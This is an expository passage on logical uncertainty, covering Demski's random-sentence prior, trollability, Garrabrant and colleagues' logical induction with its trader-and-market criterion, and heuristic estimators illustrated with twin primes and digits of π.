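In 2012 Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a prior that gives up the Gaifman condition and can be approximated by a program. It builds a theory at random, one sentence at a time. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, states it with weights that halve with each bit:

1. Start with the axioms, for example those of PA.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−length).
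3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2 and continue forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ.

The resulting probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms, and every draw has the same positive chance of producing it, so the process eventually keeps it with probability 1. For any φ, the process eventually keeps either φ or ¬φ and can't keep both. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the process keeps "φ or ψ" exactly when it keeps one of them, so their probabilities add.

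The weights look like those in the proof ratio, but they decrease with the length of axioms instead of proofs. Suppose a 30-bit sentence is consistent with PA, and together they imply a theorem whose shortest proof would fill a library. The first draw produces the sentence with probability at least 2^(−30), and the theorem then follows. The theorem therefore has a probability of at least about one in a billion, however long its proof is.

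Some dependence on notation remains. Suppose that only φ and ¬φ themselves can settle φ, and that the negation sign takes 3 bits. Whichever is drawn first settles it, and φ is eight times as likely to be drawn, so its probability is 8/9. The proof ratio gave the same figure, also an accident of notation, to claims provable only through a contradiction. If a sentence and its negation count as equally long, the probability becomes 1/2.

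Con(PA) now has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If it takes 1,000 bits to write, the first draw produces it with a probability of at least 2^(−1,000), and a similar bound holds for its negation. Both bounds are tiny, and the actual probability depends on which of the many sentences that settle the question tend to be drawn first. "PA with Con(PA) is consistent" settles it one way, and "PA is inconsistent and Goldbach's conjecture is true" settles it the other way, if PA doesn't refute the conjecture. Nothing in the procedure pushes the probability towards 1, where nearly all mathematicians would put it. A long, fruitless search for a contradiction doesn't raise it either, because each statement that a particular text is not a proof of 0 = 1 is a theorem of PA and so had probability 1 from the start.

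For the far digit of π, the exact prior does no better than the proof ratio, because it assigns probability 1 to the true digit and 0 to each of the other nine.

Any uncertainty about the digit must come from Demski's approximation, which replaces the test for consistency with a search of limited length. To estimate P(φ), the program draws sentences until it gets φ or ¬φ. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for a time t and removes the sentence if it finds one. Once it has φ or ¬φ, it records which one, increases t and starts again. Demski proves that the proportion of rounds ending in φ approaches P(φ), because the search finds any given contradiction once t is large enough.

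While t is too short to calculate the digit, the program treats "the digit is 7" as though it were independent. It can still find the short proof that two different digits can't both be right. If the ten statements are equally long and no other sentence favours one digit, each has a probability of about 1/10 by symmetry. In PA's own notation, though, small digits have shorter statements and so get higher probabilities.

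Demski also points out that the prior can't become certain of a general law by seeing examples. A sentence about a new predicate F shows why: "F holds of exactly those numbers that are not the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1, and PA is inconsistent." If PA is consistent, adding this sentence creates no contradiction, so the process keeps it with some positive probability. Because PA can check each number, the sentence implies F(0), F(1), F(2) and every later instance, but it also implies that some number lacks F. Each instance can therefore raise confidence that every number has F, but only up to a limit below 1.

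Demski's prior gives probability 1 only to theorems, because every sentence consistent with the axioms has some chance of being drawn first. But *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* shows that coherent probabilities that can be conditioned on any consistent set of statements, including infinite sets, must sometimes give probability 1 to a statement that the set doesn't prove. The proof collects infinitely many assumptions that are each evidence about a statement s but never settle it. The total evidence is infinite, which forces some unsettled statement to have probability 0 or 1.

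### Shortcomings with percentages

Mathematicians often know how common a property is without knowing which cases have it, as with primes among thousand-digit numbers. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior handles this kind of knowledge badly.

Hahn illustrates the problem with a series of unrelated statements φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(10^100), each as long as its negation. Without further information, each has probability 1/2. Suppose the reasoner then learns that exactly 90% of them are true. Each should now have a probability of about 0.9, but the process still keeps φ(i) or ¬φ(i) with equal probability. After about 2 × 10^99 statements, it has reached the limit of 10^99 false ones, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must all be true.

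For example, suppose there are ten statements and exactly one is false. The first one drawn is false with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on, down to 1/512 for both the ninth and the tenth. The probability of being true averages 90% across the ten statements, as required, but it is only 50% for the first statement and 99.8% for the last.

This would be harmless if the order were random, but shorter sentences tend to come first. In the large example, numbers with short descriptions get a probability of about 0.5, while typical numbers get almost 1. Even a number that looks random in decimal gets about 0.5 if a brief formula defines it. According to Hahn, the scheme assigns extremely high probability to short statements being exceptions to the trend, although they have no logical connection to it.

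The participants discussed three repairs, none of them a finished proposal. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximises a measure of uncertainty, with each sentence weighted by its length. Hahn found it most promising to replace what the reasoner learns, "90% of the φ(i) are true", with "a φ(i) drawn at random with the length weights is true with probability 90%". This requires a language that can refer to its own weights, which would need new symbols and a new definition of coherence. The third repair was to rely on compression, because a series of mostly true statements has a shorter description than a series of coin flips.

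### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues changed Demski's procedure so that each draw is a random program that prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the sentences already kept, the procedure adds all of it. Otherwise it discards the program.

The purpose was to get sensible probabilities before a calculation finishes, but convergence to a coherent prior guarantees nothing at any particular time. A program could give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of 93% until it had calculated the digit, and still be coherent in the limit.

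Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proposed a stronger requirement, inductive coherence, for a program that updates its probability estimates in stages. For its main condition, suppose another program can list triples of statements, reaching the n-th in time at most polynomial in n, and exactly one statement in each triple is provably true. Then the three probabilities that the estimating program gives to the n-th triple at stage n must have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows.

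This has a consequence for theorems. If a fast program can write out a series of theorems, each one can be combined with two copies of 0 = 1 to make a triple. A further condition makes the probability of 0 = 1 approach 0, so the n-th theorem's probability at stage n approaches 1. This holds even if the proofs grow so quickly that nobody could write out more than the first few. It works because the method draws programs at random. Roughly, one short program can print the entire series, and it has the same chance of turning up in every draw, however long the later proofs are.

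The same reasoning works for longer lists. For the ten statements "the 10^n-th digit of π is d", the probabilities at stage n must add up to nearly 1 when n is large, so they can't all be 93%. But the condition doesn't determine how the total is divided, so it doesn't require 1/10 for each. It also limits only the stage at which the program's probabilities must reflect a pattern, and a single stage may take exponential time or longer.

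### What no program can calculate

No program can calculate a coherent prior for PA, even approximately, because it would have to separate theorems from refutable statements. The self-referential sentence G makes that impossible, as it did for the proof ratio.

Mercier and colleagues asked whether a program could at least produce lower bounds that rise towards P(φ). They prove that no coherent prior over PA allows this, and that none allows upper bounds that fall towards P(φ). One reason is that P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), so rising lower bounds for P(¬φ) give falling upper bounds for P(φ). A program that had both could calculate P(φ) to any precision.

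Their proof shows that a coherent prior contains enough information to construct a complete, consistent extension of PA. We go through all sentences in order and choose either the sentence or its negation, so that all the choices made so far have positive joint probability. At least one of the two options always works. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can list the resulting theory.

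Some coherent priors, including Demski's, have values that a program can approach in the limit. Mercier and colleagues give a simpler example, which goes through all sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless it contradicts the theory so far. A program can follow this procedure by guessing and correcting its guesses when it finds a contradiction. The resulting prior gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, so evidence can't change it. Averaging several such priors, built from different starting assumptions about the empirical predicates, produces values between 0 and 1 that evidence can change.

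They don't regard this as satisfactory. At any given time, nobody can tell how far the current estimate is from the final value, or whether it is too high or too low. A statistician who relies on a large-sample approximation usually has some idea of how quickly it improves, but these priors come with no such guarantee.

Adding even part of the Gaifman condition also has a drawback. A weaker version requires only that a program's estimates approach 1 for every true claim of the form "every number has F", where F is checkable. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, is such a claim. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that, under some plausible further assumptions, such a program will give low probabilities to some true statements at the next level of complexity. Their result was published in MIRI's *New report* (2014).

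To see how this happens, suppose the estimates converge to a coherent prior, and let S be the self-referential sentence "for every stage there is a later stage at which the program gives S a probability below 1%". If S were false, the program would give S at least 1% at every stage from some point on. That would be a true universal claim with checkable instances, so its probability would approach 1. But the claim implies that S is false, so the probability of S would approach 0 and couldn't stay at or above 1%. S is therefore true, and its final probability is at most 1%. The same argument works with one in a million in place of 1%.

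### Checking only part of the logic

No program can check full consistency, so one option is to check only consistency under propositional logic, which ignores the meaning of "some" and "every". A program can always do this for a finite set of sentences. A prior that is coherent only in this sense can leave theorems uncertain, and the reasoner can update on each theorem once it is proved.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a weakness of this approach. Someone who chooses which proofs to present can push the probabilities up or down. Suppose A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2. A proof that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which lowers A's probability from 1/2 to 1/3. A second proof, that A implies another independent statement with probability 1/2, lowers it to 1/5. After ten such proofs it is 1/1,025. A's probability falls even if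 every consequence is true. The post compares this to losing confidence in the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a version of Demski's prior, found by Eisenstat, that lacks this weakness. It draws sentences as before but checks only propositional consistency. The new idea is to treat the random sequence as the order in which the reasoner learns the sentences. A reasoner who is shown a proof of "if A, then B" therefore updates on having received that sentence next, not just on its being true.

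This gives the probability of any sentence A a fixed minimum, because the next draw can still be A unless A propositionally contradicts what the reasoner has learned so far. If A has a weight of 2^(−10), its probability can never fall below about 0.1%, however many proofs of its consequences someone presents. The minimum shrinks as A gets longer, so a long statement has hardly any protection. The probabilities also converge to a coherent prior.

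### Reasoners with limited resources

Gaifman later relaxed the demand that every theorem have probability 1. In his 2004 paper *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, he considered a reasoner who deals with only a finite set of statements. According to Demski's summary, the reasoner's beliefs have to respect a chain of deductions only if every statement in the chain belongs to that set.

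Demski mentions a historical case of the kind the proposal allows. Marin Mersenne believed in the seventeenth century that 2^67 − 1 was prime, and its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, became known only in 1903. Multiplying them takes a few minutes by hand, so the refutation is short. But a reasoner can still assign a high probability to the number being prime without breaking any rule, unless the reasoner's set includes the lines of that multiplication.

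Hahn uses a similar definition. For statements in a finite set, P(φ) must equal P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and ¬ψ) whenever those combinations are also in the set. Two statements must have the same probability if they can be proved equivalent using only statements in the set. There are finitely many requirements, so a program can check them all, although it might take a very long time.

This makes the length of a proof matter again, in a different way from the proof ratio. A long proof usually needs many intermediate statements, so it is more likely to need one that the set lacks. For the 10^100th digit of π, a set might contain the ten possible answers, their combinations and the short proof that exactly one is true. The reasoner may then give each digit 1/10. The rules also allow 91% for 7 and 1% for each of the others, so preferring equal values requires a reason beyond these rules.

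Adding the lines of the calculation to the set would eventually force the probability of one digit to 1 and the probabilities of the others to 0. But until the set contains a complete proof, the rules may still allow each digit a probability of 1/10, however many of the lines it includes.

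## Logical induction, which prices statements before they are settled

A program whose probabilities become coherent in the limit can still give absurd ones at any given time. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a stronger test. They treat probabilities as market prices and require that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. A sequence of prices that passes is called a logical inductor, and they proved that an algorithm can produce one for any theory whose axioms a program can list.

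### The market and its traders

A deductive process lists finitely many theorems each day and never withdraws any. On day n, the standard example lists every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters. Proof length therefore determines when a theorem appears but, unlike in the proof ratio, doesn't give the theorem a weight.

Each day, every statement has a price between $0 and $1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. A trader is a program that takes the day n and writes instructions for buying and selling shares. It is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in n. The number of shares it trades can depend on prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so the number can't jump when a price changes slightly.

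Some shares never pay out because PA neither proves nor refutes their statements. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world makes each statement true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

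Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

Traders can also profit from statements that PA never settles. Fox's rule assigns probability 1/2 to each of the three statements about the consistency of PA, exactly one of which is true. Once the fact that exactly one is true is on the list, a trader who sells one share in each statement receives $1.50 and owes $1 in every plausible world. The trader can repeat this every day, so prices that follow Fox's rule fail the criterion.

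### Finding the prices

Prices and trades depend on each other. For example, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance its trades. Because trades must vary continuously with the price, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must trade nothing at some price in between. With one such sentence for each day, the n-th sentence's price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

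To see how the trades balance for a single statement, suppose that at a price of p dollars one trader buys 2 × (0.9 − p) shares and another buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 2.1 − 3p shares, which is zero at a price of 70 cents. At that price the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4.

With many statements, a trade in one can depend on the prices of others. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the traders want to buy, lowers it by the number they want to sell, and keeps it between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the traders as a group buy only shares that cost $1 and sell only shares that cost $0, so they can't gain in any world. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trades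 of day n gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The total gain over all days is then at most $1.

The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, which covers all efficient traders, and adds one trader each day. It copies each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could push a copy's losses past its budget. It then multiplies the trades of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−(k + b)), so the combined losses can't exceed $2. If some trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies could too. A tiny fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, so the combined trader would exploit them as well. But its total gain is less than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

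### Patterns that outrun their proofs

The price of each statement converges. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar traders force the limiting prices to be coherent probabilities.

The criterion's main advantage over Demski's prior is that it also restricts prices before proofs arrive. It implies inductive coherence, so if an efficient program writes out a series of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1. If that price were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait until the statement was true in every plausible world, and repeat, gaining at least 10 cents each time. A longer proof would mean a longer wait but would not reduce the gain, so the total profit would still be unlimited.

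The claims "PA has no proof of a contradiction with 10^n symbols or fewer" are an extreme example. The n-th claim is easy to write down, but by Pudlak's result the shortest PA proof of the hundredth claim has at least roughly 10^95 symbols, so the standard deductive process doesn't list that claim before about day 10^95. The price of the n-th claim on day n still approaches $1, and the same holds for any other computable function in place of 10^n, however fast it grows.

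Inductive coherence makes the prices for the 10^n-th digit of π add up to nearly $1 when n is large, but it doesn't determine how that dollar is divided among the ten possible digits. The logical induction criterion does, if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out infinitely many of these places where any given digit appears more or less often than one time in ten. The price of "the 10^n-th digit of π is 7" on day n then approaches 10 cents. If it kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell at that price and pay out only about 10 cents per share on average.

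This 1/10 comes from how often the digit appears, so unlike the proof ratio in an inconsistent theory, it doesn't depend on notation. The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that the digits look random. Even a proof that π is normal would not establish this, because the 10th, 100th, 1,000th places and so on are so sparse that the digits there could follow any pattern without affecting normality.

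Statements priced near 80 cents also turn out to be true about 80% of the time in the long run, if PA settles them and the proportion of true ones converges. The proportion may not converge if, for example, a list repeats "this far digit of π is even" ten times for one digit, 100 times for another, 1,000 times for a third, and so on. Each new group makes up about 90% of the list by the time it ends, so the proportion of true statements swings between high and low values. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of the n-th statement still approaches 50 cents if the digits are hard enough to predict. That price is right, even though the record of past predictions looks terrible on most days.

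### A minimum price for unrefuted statements

The proof ratio is undefined for Con(PA), but a logical inductor gives Con(PA) a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. A trader with $1 can keep the price from falling to zero by buying one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. These shares cost less than $1 in total, but if the price approached zero, the trader would acquire an unlimited number of them. PA never refutes Con(PA), so there would always be a plausible world in which each share was worth $1.

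A more elaborate version of this strategy gives a minimum that depends on description length. Let K(φ) be the description length of φ, with programs written in a prefix-free code, and let P∞(φ) be its limiting price. There is a constant C above zero such that, for every statement φ that PA doesn't refute,

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−K(φ)).

If PA doesn't prove φ, the limiting price is also at most 1 − C × 2^(−K(φ)). These are the Occam bounds, named after the principle of preferring simple hypotheses.

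The proof uses one trader for each whole number k. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares in any statement φ whose price is below 2^(−K(φ)) / (k + 1). It spends at most 2^(−K(φ)) dollars on each statement and at most $1 overall, because prefix-free weights add up to at most 1. (No program can calculate K exactly, but estimates that improve over time are enough.) If no constant C worked, each trader would eventually buy k + 1 shares in some statement that PA never refutes, and its holdings would be worth at least k dollars in some plausible world. A single trader combining small fractions of them could then gain without limit while risking only a limited amount.

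The weights 2^(−K(φ)) resemble those in the proof ratio, but they apply to the statement rather than its proofs, so the minimum holds even for independent statements. Demski's prior has a similar minimum, but it is based on the statement's written length and can be much smaller. For example, a statement about a number made up of a million nines is long when written in decimal but may have a short description.

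The bounds constrain actual prices only weakly, because C may be tiny. They are also almost the same for Con(PA) and its negation, whose description lengths differ by at most a small constant, so they give no reason to expect a high price for Con(PA). If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, it is true, but its limiting price is still below $1, however many even numbers computers confirm.

### Predicting truth values with Solomonoff's prior

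Solomonoff's method can also be applied more directly to mathematics by treating truth values as data. Each statement gets a number, and the N-th bit is 1 if PA proves the N-th statement and 0 if PA refutes it. A search through proofs reveals some of the bits, and Solomonoff's prior gives probabilities for the others. The prior now assigns weight to programs that print whole lists of truth values, so a proof of one statement can change the probabilities of many others.

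Some short programs fit the data perfectly but are no help with hard statements. One such program searches all proofs of up to 10^100 bits, prints the answers it finds and tosses a coin for every other statement. The number 10^100 takes few bits to describe, and people will never find a proof long enough to prove this program wrong. Programs of this kind would probably get most of the weight. For a digit of π that their searches don't settle, each of the ten possible values would then get a probability of about 1/2, as under Fox's rule.

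Levin's measure of complexity counts running time, which adds about L bits for a program that searches all proofs of up to L bits. The main alternative is a program that stores a table of the known answers, which takes about one bit per answer. If there are a million known answers and their proofs all fit in 10,000 bits, the search has a much lower complexity. If there are only 1,000 known answers and some of their proofs need a million bits, the table's complexity is lower. Neither program helps with a statement that has no known proof. A program that used good mathematical heuristics might have a lower complexity than both.

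Garrabrant and colleagues identify a further problem with starting from Solomonoff's prior and conditioning on more of PA's axioms each day. The prior assigns probability zero to the set of complete, consistent extensions of PA, because otherwise a program could use the prior to construct one, which is impossible. The joint probability of the axioms used so far therefore shrinks towards zero. Conditional probabilities divide by that number, so they may behave badly.

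A logical inductor gives these extensions positive probability in the limit, and it can also predict ordinary data. Symbols b₁, b₂ and so on, added to the language without any axioms about them, represent the bits of the data. For any finite string x, let M(x) be the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives to data beginning with x, and let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the statement that the data begin with x. Then P∞(x) is at least M(x) times a positive constant that does not depend on x.

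This bounds how much worse the inductor's limiting prices can do than Solomonoff's prior. Suppose we measure loss in bits, adding one bit each time the probability given to the actual data halves. If the constant were 2^(−100), the total loss of the limiting prices would exceed that of Solomonoff's prior by at most 100 bits, no matter how much data there was.

The reverse is not true. Consider a list with one bit for each program, where the bit must be 1 if the program halts with output 1, 0 if it halts with output 0, and can be either otherwise. No program can print such a list, and Solomonoff's prior gives the set of all such lists probability zero. The inductor's limiting prices give the set a positive probability, because a program can write out the requirements one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that whenever a program can list infinitely many statements that are jointly consistent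 with the theory, the limiting prices give a positive probability to all of them being true.

### Theories that contain a contradiction

In an inconsistent theory, the proof ratio gives every statement a value, but the logical induction criterion places no constraint on prices. Once the listed theorems contradict one another, no plausible worlds remain. A trader's holdings therefore have plausible values on only finitely many days, so those values have an upper limit and no trader exploits the market. A market that always priced "7 is even" at 99 cents and "1 + 1 = 2" at 1 cent would satisfy the criterion.

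For PA with the false axiom about π, the process eventually lists contradictory theorems. The algorithm's prices might be sensible until then, but the criterion doesn't guarantee it.

Suppositions that are consistent with PA cause no such difficulty. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at $1. If ψ is consistent with PA, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom. This holds even when ψ is the negation of Con(PA).

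A logical inductor over a consistent theory can also price claims that other theories are inconsistent. If an efficient program generates a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the n-th theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the contradictions take far longer to find.

Reasoning from a false supposition is harder. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, mathematicians could say that its failure would imply that non-modular elliptic curves exist, which many of them doubted, without also concluding that 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a logical inductor's conditional prices may be similarly reasonable while worlds in which the theorem fails are still plausible, but they don't prove this. In the limit, the supposition has a price of 0. Later valuations based on disproof length tried to handle such cases.

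### No assurance about today's price

A logical inductor would still be one if someone set all its prices to 0 on day 23, because traders can profit from that mistake only once. The same is true for any finite number of days. The criterion therefore allows a price of either 98 cents or 2 cents for Goldbach's conjecture today. The theorem about far digits of π also doesn't guarantee a price near 10 cents for the 10^100th digit on day 100, because day 100 may be too early.

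No program can calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to settle near $1. Suppose one could take any statement and any margin and name a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if PA proved the statement. A second program could then decide whether PA proves φ by searching at the same time for a proof and for a margin and a day after the named one on which the price is outside that margin. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA, so the first program can't exist.

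The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To keep traders within their budgets, it considers every assignment of true or false to the traded statements that is consistent with the listed theorems. For 100 unrelated statements, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture also can't direct the algorithm towards relevant statements. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't intend it for practical use. They suggested that a version with a limited subject, simple traders and approximate prices might work, but they hadn't tested one.

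Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, applies the logical induction criterion to programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A version with a limited search either finds a proof in time or doesn't, with no intermediate degree of confidence. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and that the price of "the other program cooperates" could provide one. The criterion's long-run guarantees could help an agent that meets a long series of such programs, if an efficient program can write out the statements about them, but the criterion allows any price for a single meeting with one unfamiliar program.

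## Heuristic arguments, which estimate without proving

Mathematicians often form a view of a conjecture from arguments that fall short of a proof. A logical inductor can learn to rely on such arguments, but only after they have made good predictions for a long time. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for rules that would apply to an argument the first time someone presents it.

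Their starting point is a default: treat quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related. Two events are independent in this sense if the chance that both happen is the product of their separate chances. (This has nothing to do with independent statements in logic.)

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate how many pairs there are up to a million from the density of primes, which is about one in ln 1,000,000, or one in 13.8. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one number in 13.8², or 191, would start a pair, giving about 5,240 pairs.

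But the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, because x has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and for any larger prime p it is (1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)², which approaches 1 as p grows. The product 2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … is about 1.32, so the estimate rises to about 6,920.

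Small numbers are also prime more often than numbers near a million. Using a density of 1/ln x at each x, instead of one in 13.8 throughout, raises the estimate to 8,248. The true number is 8,169.

The same approach suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. The expected number of pairs grows without limit, so if we also treat different pairs as independent, the probability is 1. Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as certainty, because the probability allows for chance but not for the possibility that someone will notice another relationship. For example, 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The first guess, which ignores this, is again 5,240 such pairs up to a million, and infinitely many overall with probability 1.

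If cubes were scattered at random with their actual density, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ would have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers but few small ones, about one with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Further study shows that a formula would generate every large solution from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, there can be no large ones, and the estimated probability that any solution exists drops from 1 to 0. For fourth and higher powers, the same random model gives about a 3% chance of any solution, and checking a modest number of small cases lowers it to about 0.01%.

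### What an estimator should do

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. For a statement, the quantity is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the guess is a probability. A proof checker has no opinion until it receives a valid proof or refutation, whereas an estimator always returns a number, even without any arguments. Christiano and colleagues want it to meet six requirements:

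- The estimate of a plain number, such as 7, is that number.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- After a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0, whatever other arguments people present.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of X times Y is the product of their estimates.

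They knew of no estimator that met all six, and they stated the requirements about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities only informally.

The second requirement rules out using the midpoint of the proved bounds as the estimate. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0. Fox's default of 1/2 for independent statements had the same fault.

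Their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, estimates the average result of a calculation that adds and multiplies random inputs. An argument is a list of relationships to keep track of, and the method sets all other relationships to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0, and their squares each have an average of 1. The method has found that XY and YZ both average 0.9, but nobody has asked it to track XZ. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

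1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × (average of XZ) = −1.2 + 2 × (average of XZ).

Setting the unknown average of XZ to zero gives an estimate of −1.2, but a square can't be negative. Since X and Z are both closely related to Y, a better default for XZ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which gives 0.42. This repair is practical to compute for relationships between pairs. For relationships among many quantities at once, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would discard information from the arguments, and a simple version would also break the addition rule.

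### A far digit and an unproved conjecture

The proof ratio is undefined until a proof or refutation exists, whereas a heuristic estimator starts with a guess and revises it with each new argument. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. The initial estimate is 90, because each of the 20 digits should be 4.5 on average. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all 20 digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, which is the exact sum.

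A partial argument can also change the estimate. If someone shows only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, its sixth decimal digit must be 5, 6, 7 or 8. These average 6.5, so the estimate for the sum becomes 92.

For the 10^100th digit of π, this approach gives each possible value a default probability of 1/10 until someone finds an argument about that digit. A proof that the digit is odd would raise the probabilities of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 1/5 each. The 1/10 applies to a single digit immediately, unlike a logical inductor's price of 10 cents.

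A heuristic estimate puts the probability that Goldbach's conjecture is true at almost exactly 1. The probability would be 0 if each of the infinitely many even numbers had the same fixed chance of being a counterexample, but on this estimate the chance shrinks rapidly as the numbers grow. Just above 4 × 10^18, where the computer checks end, the density of primes suggests that each even number is the sum of two primes in about 10^15 ways. If the candidate pairs are independent, the chance that none of them consists of two primes is about e^(−10^15), and all the larger even numbers add very little to the chance of a counterexample. As with twin primes, the estimate doesn't allow for relationships that nobody has noticed.

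Some statements may have no proof or refutation, even though their estimated probabilities are close to 1. Consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N digits of π are odd. If the digits behave like random digits, this is almost certain. But a proof would have to use some special structure in the digits, and there may be none. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suspect that unprovable truths of this kind are very common.

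Consistency claims are harder for the approach. If each of infinitely many possible proofs had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, every theory would almost certainly be inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues discuss two replies to this problem for set theory, but consider it too early to say whether either works. The first is that the axioms of set theory describe sets built up in stages, which makes it plausible that something satisfies them all. The second is to count a proof that a good argument exists as evidence, much as Squark's evidence logic does. Set theory proves that each finite group of its axioms has a consistency proof, so an estimator with this rule might conclude that the whole theory is consistent.

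Proof length doesn't affect any of these estimates, but Christiano and colleagues do count length when they measure how well an argument explains a fact. They tentatively score an argument by the logarithm of the estimate it produces, minus the argument's length. For example, a circuit of logic gates might output 1 for all 2^20 settings of its 20 input bits. If each output had an even chance of being 1, the probability of this would be 2^(−1,048,576), so the score with no explanation is −1,048,576. Checking every input raises the estimate to 1, but that proof is at least about a million bits long, so the score hardly improves. A 1,000-bit proof would also raise the estimate to 1, and its score would be −1,000.

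Raising 2 to the power of a proof's score gives 2^(−length), which is what the proof contributes to the proof ratio. But here the number measures how well the proof explains the statement, not how likely the statement is to be true. Christiano and colleagues think the formula is too crude as it stands, because some steps of an argument are much less surprising than others.

### Choosing which true arguments to present

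A correct argument can make an estimate worse. The sum of the 20 digits was really 78, but the proof about √101 moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can do far more damage. Consider the infinite sum

±1 ± 1/2^(2/3) ± 1/3^(2/3) ± 1/4^(2/3) ± …,

where a complicated calculation with no visible pattern determines each sign. The estimate starts at 0. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the true sum is probably within about 4 of zero. But someone who presents only terms with a plus sign can raise the estimate to 100 with about 150,000 correct calculations, and there is no limit to how far they can push it. Someone else can then push it back down by presenting the minus signs, so the estimate need never settle.

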